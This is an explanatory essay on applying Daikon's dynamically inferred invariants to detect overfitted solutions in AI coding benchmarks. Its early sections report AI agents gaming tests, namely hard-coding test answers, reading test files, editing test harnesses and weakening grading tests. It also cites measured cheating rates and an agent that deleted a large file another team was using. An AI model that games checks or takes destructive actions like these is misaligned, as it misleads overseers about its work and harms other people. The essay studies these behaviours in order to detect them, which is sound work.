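# Dynamically inferred invariants as a check on coding benchmarks

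## Passing the tests and meeting the specification

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI model writes or repairs software. For each task, the model submits a program or a patch (a set of changes to existing code), and a script runs a fixed set of tests on it. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. But each test checks only particular inputs, so a program can pass them all without doing what the task requires.

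Dynamic invariant detection, a software engineering technique, may help to find programs that pass the tests without meeting the specification. A detector such as Daikon records the values of a program's variables while the program runs, then reports properties that held on every recorded run, such as a result never being negative or a list never changing length. If an incorrect program violates properties that a correct one satisfies, the difference could expose the error.

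### How a benchmark grades

Some benchmarks give the model a stub (a single function's name, arguments and a short description) and ask it to write the body. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for observing how models cheat, puts small tasks of this sort in a directory with a solution template, a file of test cases and a script that runs the solution on them. An agent (a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps) can open everything in the directory. A random 30% of the original test cases, up to ten, are kept outside it, and the agent is not told they exist.

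Other benchmarks ask for a change to a large existing project. SWE-bench, the best known of these, gives the model the text of an issue, usually a bug report, and a snapshot of the whole code repository from before the fix. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a small coding agent on about 1,500 synthetic tasks in this format. They describe each task as also containing a reference solution, which the model never sees, and two groups of grading tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and pass once the reference solution is in place, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, so they check that the rest of the project still works. The reference solution serves to validate the tests, and the submission's grade depends on the tests alone.

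The specification defines the correct output for every permitted input, and it nearly always covers many more inputs than the test suite. Suppose a task asks for the number of days in a given month of the Gregorian calendar, for any year from 1 to 9999. There are 119,988 permitted inputs, but the suite might test only four: January 2023, February 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. Let *D* be the set of permitted inputs and *T* the set of tested ones. A submission passes if its output is right for every input in *T*, and it is correct if its output is right for every input in *D*. Every correct submission therefore passes, but a submission can also pass while giving a wrong output for some other input in *D*. Such a submission is called an overfitted solution.

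Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, audited 39 benchmarks and studies of this problem. According to them, whether correctness can be inferred from passing tests depends on which behaviours the suite covers, whether its expected outcomes are right, and whether the tests ran properly. A test can run a faulty line without checking the value it produces, so executing the code behind a behaviour is not enough to cover that behaviour.

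Kim and colleagues measured the gap for their own tasks by extracting the requirements from each problem statement and counting how many matched at least one grading test. On average, 28.1% of a task's requirements had a match in the first batch and 37.6% in the fifth. A model wrote these tasks and their new tests, so test suites written by human developers may do better. But counting a requirement as covered when it matches one test is lenient, and most of the requirements still had no match.

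The task text can also be incomplete. Kim and colleagues kept the tests fixed and varied only the wording of a task that required a program to find the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. Every attempt by the agent failed when the text did not specify whether an interval includes its endpoints, and half passed when it did. A failed test therefore does not prove that a submission is bad either, since the test may require something that the task never stated.

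### Four kinds of overfitted solution

Overfitted solutions arise in several ways, and a check that catches one kind may be useless against another.

The crudest way to pass the tests without meeting the specification is to write a program that stores the answers to the tested inputs. In the calendar task, this would be a table with four entries, which would earn full marks but have no answer for the other 119,984 inputs. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, reports a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a hash table (a structure for looking up stored entries) with the test inputs memorised in it. In *EvilGenie*, the agent can get the same effect by submitting a solution that reads the file of test cases when it runs. Programs like these are special-cased solutions, which recognise the tested inputs and return stored answers, or handle only those inputs.

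A repair may partly work and still be too narrow for the stated problem. Ahmed and Shinnar (2025), in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, give an example from astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The reported bug was that double quotes turned into single quotes when the code handled a null string. A model's initial patch failed a test for this issue, so the model revised it to call a text-replacement function three times. The revised patch passed, but Ahmed and Shinnar judged that it was aimed only at that test. Other cases are less clear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a patch to Carbon, a PHP library for dates. After finding that the visible tests set certain conversion factors to their defaults and expected calendar arithmetic, the agent added a branch that checks whether the factors differ from the defaults. The branch might be what the project needs, or it might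 only reflect how one test is configured. The paper lists it as a risk of overfitting, which seems as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

A patch can also stop a failure by removing functionality. Suppose the calendar function belongs to a program that exports appointments, and the export crashes on 29 February. A patch that skips every appointment on that date ends the crash. It passes a test that checks only whether the export finishes, but users lose their appointments. Early automatic repair tools had similar problems. Wu and colleagues recount an audit of archived patches in which some passed their tests but violated the program's functionality.

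Finally, a submission can overlook a requirement through an honest mistake. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1900 was not one. If a programmer forgets this and checks only for divisibility by four, the code will pass the whole suite above but give February the wrong number of days in 75 of the 9,999 years. Kim and colleagues found a comparable error in their agent, which read "-1 hour 30 minutes" as minus 60 plus 30 minutes when the task meant minus 90. The grading tests caught this error, but a suite without negative durations would have missed it. Roughly a fifth of the agent's failures on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked tasks, came from misreading the specification.

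The calendar example also shows that some of these faults are much easier to detect than others. The stored table fails on almost any permitted input outside the test suite. The leap-year error affects only 75 of the 119,988 permitted inputs, so four inputs picked at random would reveal it about once in 400 tries.

The definition does not depend on intent. The agent that patched Carbon left a remark about the tests in its working notes, which is useful evidence of how the branch came about, but the branch would compute the same results without the remark. *SpecBench* therefore measures behaviour. Its visible tests exercise features one at a time, its held-out tests combine those features as a real user would, and the gap between the two pass rates measures how far an agent has fitted the visible tests. People overfit too, and Wu and colleagues note that an early study of the problem found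 it in patches by novice programmers.

An agent can also get a false pass by tampering with the test harness, the scripts and files that run the tests and record the verdict. In *EvilGenie*, an agent can edit the testing files so that everything passes, and *The Verification Horizon* lists this kind of tampering separately from overfitting to visible tests. The false verdict then comes from the harness and not from the program's behaviour, so watching the program run is the wrong way to detect it. Restoring the original files and running the tests again fixes this, and Kim and colleagues' infrastructure did so automatically. They confirmed attempts at cheating in about 2% to 3% of runs, mostly attempts to weaken a grading test, and none of the attempts produced a false pass. Restoring the files would not catch a stored table or a leap-year slip, because programs with either one still pass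 the original tests.

### Passing one suite and failing another

Ahmed and Shinnar, with two colleagues at IBM Research, measured how often a patch passes one reasonable test for an issue but fails others for the same issue. They used two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 Python tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the repair pipeline Agentless produced a patch. A separate tool, e-Otter++, used the issue to generate a test meant to reproduce the reported problem. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden.

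They then ran each generated test on the code before and after the patch. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the test went from failing to passing in 229 tasks, and in 50 of those the patch failed the withheld tests. With GPT-4o, the test went from failing to passing in 176 tasks, and in 58 of those the patch failed the withheld tests.

If the generated test had not gone from failing to passing, a model acting as critic then examined the execution logs and chose whether to revise the code or the test. A revised pair replaced the previous one if it scored higher on a reward with three equal parts: the test fails on the old code, it passes on the new code, and it covers the changed lines. This refinement loop ran for at most 15 rounds.

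| Model | Stage | Pass the generated test | Of these, fail the withheld tests | Conditional rate | Share of all 449 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Initial patches | 229 | 50 | 21.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | Initial patches | 176 | 58 | 33.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 | 35.9% | 15.8% |

The overall rates rise by only a few points, which hides how often the additional patches failed. For each model, refinement got 22 more patches past the generated test, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the withheld tests. Hiding the generated test from the model during refinement did not solve the problem. Between 57% and 72% of the patches that then passed it still failed the withheld tests, though the samples contained only 14 to 18 patches. The model still had the information that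 some test had not yet passed, which was apparently enough to guide its changes.

These rates are conditional. Of the patches that pass the generated test, 21.8% fail the withheld ones. The share of all tasks is much lower because its denominator also includes tasks whose patches failed the generated test. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the generated tests. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, e-Otter++ produced a test that properly reproduced the issue for 63% of tasks, so a patch could pass a test that misrepresented the issue. In other cases the withheld tests may have been too strict and rejected a sound patch. Wu and colleagues interpret the figures as disagreement between generated tests and the benchmark's tests, for two models in one setup, and they caution that other forms of test-guided refinement might do better.

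The rates also don't measure how many tasks marked as solved on a SWE-bench leaderboard have incorrect patches. A patch that fails the withheld tests earns no credit there. A benchmark's users should worry about patches that pass the withheld tests but violate the specification, and this study counts every such patch as a success. Ahmed and Shinnar concede that the benchmark's tests are a proxy for correctness and that they have no good way to measure overfitting to them.

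They did this partly by showing the models the benchmark's own fail-to-pass tests and hiding only the pass-to-pass tests. Of the patches that then passed the revealed tests, 13 of 223 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 194 for GPT-4o broke something that the hidden tests checked. So a patch can pass even a developer's test for the issue and still break other behavior. Line coverage would not have distinguished good patches from bad in the main experiment either. The generated tests ran an average of 95% of the changed lines in patches that also passed the withheld tests, and 90% in those that did not.

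Both models are now well behind the current ones. For newer agents, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at the other end of the table, with 62.8%. Neither figure is a rate of overfitted solutions, because cheating in these scenarios includes other behavior, such as tampering with the scorer, and excludes honestly overlooked requirements. In one example, an agent told to free some disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

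The benchmarks lack a statement of the specification that a computer can check on inputs that no test covers. Parts of such a statement can be very simple. In the calendar task, the result always lies between 28 and 31, and a detector might infer that property from runs of a correct solution on enough dates. The stored table would violate the property on the first new input for which it had no entry, but the solution with the leap-year error would satisfy it in every year, including 1900. Could properties inferred from runs supply part of the missing specification, and would overfitted solutions violate that part?

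## How Daikon infers an invariant from program runs

An invariant is a property that is true at a certain place in a program, for example that an array is sorted whenever a search begins. *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants* (Ernst, 2000) argues that most programmers have invariants in mind while they write code but rarely write them down. Michael Ernst developed a method for inferring them from program runs as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and first published it in 1999 with Jake Cockrell, William Griswold and David Notkin. The invariants their tool, Daikon, reports depend on which properties it can express and how it chooses among them.

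Daikon first adds recording instructions to the program, a step called instrumentation. The user has to supply the inputs for the runs, and the rest is automatic.

### Recording the values

The instrumented program runs as usual and also writes the values of its variables to a file or directly to the inference engine. Daikon records these values at program points, mainly the entry and exit of each procedure. A procedure with several return statements has an exit point for each one, plus a combined exit point for all of them. Each time execution reaches a program point, the instrumented code writes one row of values, which Ernst calls a sample. These rows make up the trace.

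A row recorded at a method's exit contains the parameters, the return value, the fields of reachable objects, and the values the variables had at entry, which Daikon writes as orig(x). Local variables are missing because the existing front ends record only what is visible from outside the method. The results therefore describe a method as its caller sees it, which is useful for comparing two solutions that share a signature but work differently inside.

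Daikon can miss a program's answer if the program only prints it. Ernst ran Daikon on 424 student programs and found that some calculated key values inside a print statement without storing them, so the trace did not contain those values. A benchmark task that asks for printed output would have the same problem unless someone rewrote the program to return its answer.

### Striking out candidates

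Daikon generates candidate invariants from templates such as x = a or x < y, where x and y are variables and a is a constant. The basic algorithm fills each template with every suitable combination of variables at a program point, initially treats all the resulting candidates as true, and tests them against one row at a time. When a row contradicts a candidate, the algorithm permanently discards it.

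Suppose a tester runs a correct solution to the calendar task on eight inputs, starting with the four in the benchmark's test suite. The last column of this table tracks a few of the candidate invariants.

| Row | month | year | return | Candidates that this row strikes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2023 | 31 | (none) |
| 2 | 2 | 2023 | 28 | return = 31 |
| 3 | 2 | 2024 | 29 | year = 2023; return = 34 − 3 × month |
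| 4 | 4 | 2024 | 30 | return has at most three values |
| 5 | 12 | 1999 | 31 | month has at most three values |
| 6 | 2 | 1900 | 28 | year has at most three values |
| 7 | 7 | 20 | 31 | return < year |
| 8 | 11 | 4 | 30 | month < year |

The odd-looking formula in row 3 comes from the template for linear relations. Two points determine a line, and the first two rows give return = 34 − 3 × month. The formula gives 28 days for February 2024, but the function returned 29.

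Daikon can adjust some candidates to fit a new value. For example, the lower bound on the return value starts at 31, drops to 28 in row 2 and stays there. Daikon can also add new values to a candidate that lists the values observed so far, but only up to a maximum, which is three by default according to the Daikon user manual (2025). The fourth distinct return value, in row 4, therefore eliminates that candidate.

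The candidates that survive all eight rows include month < return, return ≥ 28 and return ≤ 31, all of which are true of the Gregorian calendar. If the tester had stopped after the benchmark's four tests, month < year and return < year would also have survived. These are spurious invariants that held only because those four tests all used recent years. Ruling them out required new inputs with years from the first few decades of the calendar.

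Even a small program can produce millions of candidate invariants. Daikon generated 5,497,210 for tcas, one of Ernst's test programs, which has 136 lines of C code and handles aircraft collision avoidance. The trace falsified 99.6% of them. False candidates tend to fail within a few rows, so Daikon uses most of its computing time checking the ones that have not been falsified.

### What the templates can state

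Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*, counted 75 kinds of invariant that Daikon checks. Most of them belong to a few families:

| Family | Typical forms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constants and small value sets | x = a; x is one of {a, b, c} | A February result is 28 or 29 |
| Ranges | x ≥ a; x ≤ b; x ≠ 0 | return ≥ 28 |
| Orderings | x = y; x < y; x ≤ y; x ≠ y | month < return |
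| Linear relations | y = ax + b; z = ax + by + c | end = start + length |
| Standard functions | z = min(x, y); z = xy; x = y² | area = width × height |
| Array properties | a is sorted; every element ≥ c; x is in a; a is the reverse of b | The returned list is in ascending order |
| Before and after | x = orig(x); x = orig(x) + 1 | A call leaves its input list unchanged |

Daikon's templates relate at most three variables, because Ernst wanted to limit the computation. A program point with 20 variables has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and relations among four variables would add 4,845 combinations for each template.

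Daikon also creates derived variables, which are expressions that the program may never store, such as the length of an array, the sum of its elements or the element at a certain index. It treats them like any other variable, so the template for x < y can yield "i is less than the length of a". Ernst tested Daikon on a short array-summing program from a textbook by David Gries, which gives a formal specification for each of its programs. From runs on 100 random arrays, Daikon recovered almost the whole specification, reporting that at the exit the result S equalled the sum of array B and that B had not changed.

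Ernst and colleagues also work through the example of a class that implements a stack in a fixed-size array. Daikon found that the index of the top item always lies between −1 and the last position in the array, and that every slot above the top is empty. It also found that the method isFull returns true exactly when the top item occupies the last slot, which is all the method is supposed to do. But Daikon also reported that no item on the stack is ever null, which was true only because the tests never pushed a null item. Its output does not distinguish this property from the correct ones.

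A spurious invariant can hide the real one, as in another of Ernst's examples, the inc function, which adds y to a stored number and returns the result. In the seven calls that Ernst lists, y is always 1, so the trace supports the properties "y = 1" and "the stored number equals its original value plus 1". The real invariant, that the number grows by y, also holds in every call, but it follows from the other two properties, and Daikon tries to leave out anything that its other results imply.

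Many specifications depend on conditions, which Daikon handles only partly. It can split the trace by a condition, look for invariants in each part and report the results as implications. Two of its built-in conditions are which return statement ran and whether a boolean method returned true. The user can supply others in a file. With the condition month = 2, for example, Daikon could learn that February has 28 or 29 days. The leap-year rule is harder to infer because it combines three divisibility tests, and the template for remainders is off by default.

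Other default settings also limit what Daikon reports. Daikon tracks the bounds of 28 and 31 on the calendar result, but according to the Daikon manual it prints a bound only if the constant is between −1 and 2. It would not print the set {28, 29, 30, 31} either, because the set has too many members. To see one of these invariants, the tester would have to widen the range of printable bounds or raise the maximum set size to four. The templates for "this array contains no duplicates" and "every element of this array appears in that one" are also off by default, though they would suit many small benchmark tasks. Testers who use Daikon to check benchmark solutions therefore need to choose its settings carefully, ideally before seeing any submissions.

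### Trimming the output

The trace for tcas left 23,687 candidates standing, far too many for anyone to read. Daikon has several ways to shorten the list.

If two or more variables are equal in every row, Daikon picks one as the leader and reports further properties only for that one. If a = b and a > d, it prints both but omits b > d. Similarly, if x is 5 in every row, Daikon doesn't need to check whether x is odd or at least 5. It also drops weaker properties that follow from stronger ones, so x > 0 replaces x ≥ 0. If a property holds at the entry and exit of every public method of a class, Daikon reports it once, as a property of the class. Ernst and colleagues report that these optimizations together cut the number of invariants Daikon has to check by 99%.

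Another filter removes meaningless comparisons. A companion tool called DynComp tracks which variables interact as the program runs, for example by being added together, and sorts them into groups. Daikon then compares only variables from the same group. Daikon's *Front ends and instrumentation* gives the example of winterDays < year, which is true but meaningless because one variable counts days and the other identifies a year. Ernst tested an earlier version, which analysed the source code instead, on three small C programs. It reduced the average number of other variables comparable to each variable from 8.8 to 0.6, and the number of reported invariants fell to 55% of the original total.

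In the calendar task, this filter could remove the spurious invariant `month < year` without any new inputs, as long as the solution never combines the two variables. It would probably also remove `month < return`, which is true, but only because a year has fewer months than a month has days.

For tcas, Daikon dropped 9,985 of the surviving candidates as redundant and another 10,694 because they might have held by chance. It reported the remaining 3,008, about 22 per line of code.

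This trimming can mislead a tester who compares Daikon's printed output for two programs. Suppose the reference solution yields x ≥ 0 and a submission yields x > 0. The submission satisfies x ≥ 0 on every run, but that property is absent from its output. A property can also be absent because a different variable became the leader, because the program has too few rows, or because the relevant constant falls outside the printable range. None of these reasons means that a run falsified the property. To find out whether one did, the tester has to check the property against the submission's own runs, using tools included with Daikon.

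### Ruling out coincidence

A property can survive every row simply because there were very few rows. Daikon therefore calculates a confidence for each surviving candidate and reports it only if the confidence exceeds a limit, 0.99 by default. Each template has its own formula. For the ordering a < b, the manual gives

confidence = 1 − 1/2ⁿ,

where n is the number of samples. The formula treats each sample as a coin toss, as if a < b were equally likely to be true or false. The chance of n successes in a row is then 1/2ⁿ.

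With n samples, the confidence is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which exceeds 0.99 only when 2ⁿ is greater than 100. Six samples give a confidence of 1 − 1/64, or about 0.984, and seven give 1 − 1/128, or about 0.992. An ordering relation therefore needs at least seven samples, none of which contradicts it.

In the calendar example, the benchmark's four tests give a confidence of only 0.9375, which is too low for Daikon to report any ordering relation. After row 7, Daikon would report month < return, but it would also report the spurious month < year, which only row 8 contradicts.

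More samples don't reliably solve this problem, because the confidence is not the probability that a property is true for all permitted inputs. The property month < year is false for only 78 of the 119,988 permitted inputs, such as December of the year 5. Random testing would take about 1,500 runs on average to find one of them. After 1,000 random runs, the formula would give a confidence indistinguishable from 1, but there would still be about an even chance that no run had contradicted the false property.

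Other templates can need many more samples. Ernst's test for x ≠ 0 assumes that x is spread evenly over a range of r values including zero, so the probability of never seeing zero in s samples is (1 − 1/r)ˢ. If r is 20, Daikon needs 90 samples to bring this probability below 1%. A range limit passes its test if values are about as common near the limit as elsewhere and then stop abruptly, or if the extreme value itself is unusually common.

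The choice of inputs can matter as much as their number. Ernst ran the array-summing program on two sets of 100 random arrays. In the first set, the lengths and elements were spread evenly between fixed limits, and Daikon reported as invariants that each array had between 7 and 13 elements and that each element was between −100 and 100. The second set came from an exponential distribution, in which large values become steadily rarer without a sharp cutoff. For this set, Daikon reported no such limits, and its output almost matched the formal specification. Since the program was the same, the extra properties reported for the first set described only the inputs.

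The current default limit is also fairly generous, at a 1% probability of coincidence. Ernst considered that level too lenient because a detector that checks millions of candidates could then report thousands of spurious invariants. A stricter limit would remove some of them but require more samples for every genuine property.

Benchmark tests are often a poor source of samples for inferring invariants. Ernst notes that an efficient test suite, which executes each statement as few times as possible, would be bad for invariant detection because generalising requires repetition. A tester who wants useful invariants from a reference solution should therefore run it on many more inputs than the benchmark supplies.

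### Likely invariants and their relatives

Daikon reports only likely invariants. A likely invariant is a property that held at a program point on every observed run but may not hold on all runs.

A proved invariant holds on every possible run, because a person or a static verifier (a tool that reasons about code without running it) has shown that no input can violate it. Daikon can propose properties for a verifier to try to prove. In one set of Java programs, the verifier ESC/Java proved over 95% of Daikon's proposals. But a proof shows only that the program has the property. A verifier could prove that the calendar solution with the leap-year error follows its faulty rule in every year, even though the solution violates the specification.

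An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code to express what somebody intended, and the program checks it as it runs. A likely invariant only describes what the program did, even when Daikon prints it in the form of an assertion.

A test specifies one input and usually the exact output, while a likely invariant applies to every visit to a program point but normally allows many outputs. For example, "the result is at most 31" applies to all 119,988 calendar inputs and rules out a result of 45, but it would accept 31 days for February. A test for February 2023 would catch that error but would not check any other month.

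Daikon's templates also can't express a relation between two separate runs. In a program that calculates postage, for example, a heavier parcel should never cost less to send than a lighter one. Checking this requires the weights and prices from two calls, but each row of the trace describes only one. Ernst and colleagues mention a tool by Henkel and Diwan that looks for relations across calls, such as the rule that pushing an item onto a stack and then popping it restores the original stack. A tester using Daikon might get around this limit by writing a wrapper that calls the postage function twice and passes both weights and both prices to a dummy procedure. All four values would then appear in a single row, but someone would first have to think of comparing two calls.

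### Languages with a front end

The inference engine does not depend on the language of the program being analyzed. It reads traces in a standard format, which language-specific front ends produce. The Daikon home page lists C, C++, C#, Eiffel, F#, Java, Perl and Visual Basic, and also spreadsheet files. The Java front end requires version 8 or later, and the one for C and C++ works only on 64-bit Linux. The front ends for Eiffel and the .NET languages (C#, F# and Visual Basic) are separate downloads, as is one for LLVM, an intermediate code format that many compilers can produce. An earlier version of Daikon also supported Lisp.

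The list does not include Python, which is a serious practical obstacle because SWE-bench Verified and many other coding benchmarks consist of Python tasks. The LLVM front end doesn't help with ordinary Python programs, since the standard Python interpreter doesn't compile them to LLVM.

For a small task, a tester could get around this with the spreadsheet converter. A few lines of Python can write each call's arguments and result as a row in a CSV file, which Daikon's script converts into a trace. Daikon creates orig(x) variables by matching method entries with exits, so the tester would have to record any before-and-after values in separate columns. This is manageable for a single function, as in the calendar task, but would be laborious for a patch that affects dozens of methods in a large repository.

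A full Python front end would also have to determine whether each variable holds a number, a string or an array, because Daikon requires this information and Python code often doesn't declare it. Perl's front end solves the same problem by running the program twice, first to infer the types and then to record the trace. If a value in the second run doesn't fit the inferred type, the Perl front end may convert it silently, for example by recording a non-numeric string as zero. A Python front end would also have to flatten nested lists and dictionaries, because the inference engine accepts only single values and one-dimensional arrays. The way it flattened them would determine which properties Daikon could find.

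## What agreement across many runs can reveal

Checking benchmark solutions with inferred invariants depends on three premises. The properties that held on the observed runs must also hold on other permitted inputs, or correct solutions would violate them too. A special-cased solution must behave differently from a correct one on some input outside the tests. That difference must violate at least one of the inferred properties, or the check will miss it.

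By definition, a special-cased solution behaves differently from a correct one on some inputs, but that can mean nearly every input or one in hundreds of millions. The benchmark's own tests are the worst inputs for finding the difference. Whether the invariants hold more widely, and whether a wrong answer contradicts them, depends on which inputs the tester runs and which properties the detector can express.

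### The same trace gives the same invariants

Daikon infers invariants from the trace, so if two programs produce the same values at the same program points, it reports the same invariants for both under the same settings. In the calendar task, a correct solution that calculates the answers and a program that looks them up in the four-entry table both return 31, 28, 29 and 30 on the four tests, so their trace rows at the function's entry and exit are identical.

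Adding tests doesn't help, because every submission that passes a test of the whole return value has to return that value. The values recorded at the function's entry and exit are therefore the same for all passing submissions. *Improving Test Suites via Operational Abstraction* (Harder, Mellen and Ernst, 2003) notes that a program's internal structure does not affect invariant detection, and mentions this as an ordinary feature of black-box testing, which considers only inputs and outputs. But it rules out the easiest version of the check, which is to run Daikon on the benchmark's tests and read the output.

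One of their examples shows how long the ambiguity can last. A simple detector monitors a function that returns the absolute value of x. After the inputs 5, 1 and 4, it reports that x is at least 1 and that the return value equals x. A faulty function that always returned x would produce the same report. The next input, −1, distinguishes the two functions. Then −6 and 0 remove the remaining spurious limits, and four other inputs in the sequence change nothing.

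The DynComp filter is a partial exception, because it tracks how a program combines its variables as well as their values. A function that computes a square root normally compares its result with its argument, while a table lookup may never combine the two. For the lookup, DynComp might put the argument and result in separate groups, and Daikon would stop reporting relations between them. The missing relations would at most hint at a lookup, since many correct programs also don't combine their variables.

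To do better, the tester needs information that the rows from the tests lack. The obvious source is new inputs, because a stored table has no answers for them. Another is values recorded inside the program, where a lookup and a calculation do different things. Recording internal values works best for patches to an existing project, because the old and new versions still share most of their functions. Two solutions written from scratch may share no program points except the entry and exit.

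The tests may also leave some outputs unchecked. The patch described earlier stops a calendar export from crashing by skipping every appointment on 29 February. Suppose Daikon observes the old code on calendars that don't trigger the crash, and infers that the number of appointments written equals the number in the calendar. The patched code then runs on the benchmark's test, which has three appointments, one of them on 29 February, and writes two. The test still passes, but the trace contradicts the invariant, so the problem can be detected without any new input.

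### Integer square roots by hand

A small example, worked by hand rather than produced by Daikon, shows how much depends on the choice of property. The task is to return the integer square root of a whole number n ≥ 0, which is the largest whole number whose square is at most n. The benchmark tests the inputs 0, 1, 3, 4, 10, 16, 50 and 99, for which the correct results are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. A special-cased submission stores these eight answers and returns 0 for every other input.

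Three simple properties hold on all eight runs: n ≥ 0, result ≥ 0 and result ≤ n. They also hold for every permitted input, so none is spurious. The tester now tries n = 25, for which the right answer is 5.

| Property | Correct solution returns 5 | Table returns 0 | Table returns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n ≥ 0 | holds | holds | holds |
| result ≥ 0 | holds | holds | violated |
| result ≤ n | holds | holds | holds |
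| result² ≤ n | holds | holds | holds |
| (result + 1)² > n | holds | violated | violated |

The table that returns 0 satisfies all three simple properties, even though it is wrong on almost every permitted input. A table with −1 as its fallback value is just as bad, but it violates one of them. Whether a check of these properties catches such a submission therefore depends only on an arbitrary choice of fallback value.

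The last two rows together are the full specification, and they expose both tables. Daikon has a template for one variable being the square of another, but it would not normally propose this pair of inequalities. A tester could record result² and (result + 1)² as extra columns in the trace, which would turn both inequalities into ordinary comparisons between variables. But a tester who knows to add them has practically written the specification already, and might as well check it directly.

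A tester without the full specification can still run the submission on fresh inputs and infer its invariants again from those runs alone. On 2, 5, 8, 20, 25, 30, 64 and 80, the first table yields "result = 0", which seven of the eight benchmark tests contradict. This comparison requires two separate traces of the same submission, but no reference solution. If the traces were merged, the tested inputs would rule out "result = 0" and the tester would never see it.

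Correct solutions can also produce such contradictions. On the same fresh inputs, a correct solution yields the invariant "result ≥ 1", which the benchmark's test of n = 0 contradicts. One contradiction at the edge of the input range is much weaker evidence than seven spread across it, so the tester would have to check which inputs cause the contradictions.

Both approaches could miss a slightly better table. Suppose that for an n it doesn't contain, the table returns the stored answer for the nearest tested number below n. For both 20 and 25 it finds 16 and returns 4, which is right for 20 but wrong for 25. On the eight fresh inputs it gets four right and four wrong, but its results vary sensibly and always satisfy all three simple properties, so only (result + 1)² > n exposes the errors.

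A spurious invariant can even lead a tester to flag the correct solution and accept the first table. The eight tests also support "result ≤ 9", which Daikon might print if the tester had widened its printable range of constants. For n = 144, the correct solution returns 12 and violates this property, while the table returns 0 and satisfies it.

An honest submission might return int(math.sqrt(n)) in Python, which calculates the square root in floating-point arithmetic and drops the fractional part. This is right for every n below about 4.5 quadrillion. But at n = 2⁵⁴ − 1, Python rounds n up to 2⁵⁴ before taking the root, so the function returns 134,217,728, one more than the correct answer. The result still satisfies all the simple properties. It violates result² ≤ n, but a tester would detect this only by trying such an input. Failures of this kind occur just below perfect squares, and random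 inputs near 2⁵⁴ would hit one about once in 270 million tries.

### How long a false property survives

The number of runs needed to eliminate a spurious invariant depends on how often it is untrue. Suppose a fraction p of the permitted inputs contradict it. One random input fails to do so with probability 1 − p. If the tester makes n independent runs (n now counts runs), the property survives all of them with probability

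(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a false property has a probability p = 0.01 of being violated in each run, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500. To reduce that chance to 1%, the tester needs roughly 4.6/p runs, or about 460 here. The spurious calendar property month < year, which has 78 exceptions, would require about 7,100 runs.

The same formula gives the chance that random fresh inputs miss a fault. For the stored square-root table, p is almost 1, so a single fresh input will nearly always produce a wrong answer. The leap-year error is about as rare as the exceptions to month < year, and 1,000 random dates would miss it slightly more than half the time. A tester who sees the first violation after a thousand runs without one therefore cannot tell from its rarity whether it comes from a fault or from a spurious invariant.

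All of this assumes that each run is an independent draw from the permitted inputs. If a suite of 500 tests consists of 50 random inputs repeated ten times each, only the 50 count, and a property with p = 0.01 has a 61% chance of surviving. Similar tests cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. A calendar suite could contain thousands of different dates and never contradict month < year if every date fell after the year 1900. Loops can also inflate the count, because one test can reach a program point a thousand times and produce a thousand rows that all depend on the same input. Daikon's confidence formula counts samples, so it can greatly overstate the evidence in these cases.

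Ernst found that inferred invariants depended little on the choice of test suite as long as the suite was large enough, but also warned that a property can hold for 10,000 executions and still not be true in general. Harder and colleagues measured how quickly the invariants settle as a suite grows. For each of their C programs, they had a pool of between 1,052 and 13,585 tests, and they treated the invariants from the full pool as correct. They scored smaller random suites by averaging the share of reported invariants that were correct and the share of correct invariants that were reported.

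The score rose steeply at first and levelled off at about 15 tests, where it averaged 0.81 across seven programs. The number of faults the suites detected kept rising quickly until about 53 tests. Stable output is therefore a poor reason to stop testing, because a noticeable share of the invariants can still be missing or wrong after they stop changing much, and further tests correct them slowly.

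A spurious invariant is still useful because it suggests which inputs to try next. Ernst and colleagues point out that "x > 0" may mean nobody tried zero or a negative number, and "x < 10" may mean nobody tried a large one. Harder and colleagues used this idea to build a method for choosing tests. It considers candidate tests one at a time, keeps those that change the inferred invariants, and stops after 50 in a row change nothing.

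They compared the resulting suites with suites chosen to execute every branch of the code. On average, the invariant-based suites were two-thirds the size and detected slightly more faults (50.2% against 48.6%). After adjusting for size, the invariant-based suites did better on 65 of 163 individual faults and worse on 33, with no significant difference on the other 65. Most of the advantage came from faults that changed a calculated value without changing the program's branches, as the leap-year slip or a wrong constant usually would. But a fault counted as detected only if the faulty program's output differed from a correct version's, so the invariants helped to choose revealing inputs but weren't used to determine which outputs were wrong.

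### New inputs that violate old invariants

Other researchers infer properties from a program's passing tests, run the program on new inputs and flag any input that makes it violate a property. *Tool-Assisted Unit Test Selection Based on Operational Violations* (Xie and Notkin, 2003) applies this method to 11 small Java classes. Daikon inferred the properties, and Jtest, a commercial tool, generated inputs intended to violate them. Four of the classes were student solutions to MIT programming assignments and had passed all the instructors' tests, so they closely resemble benchmark submissions.

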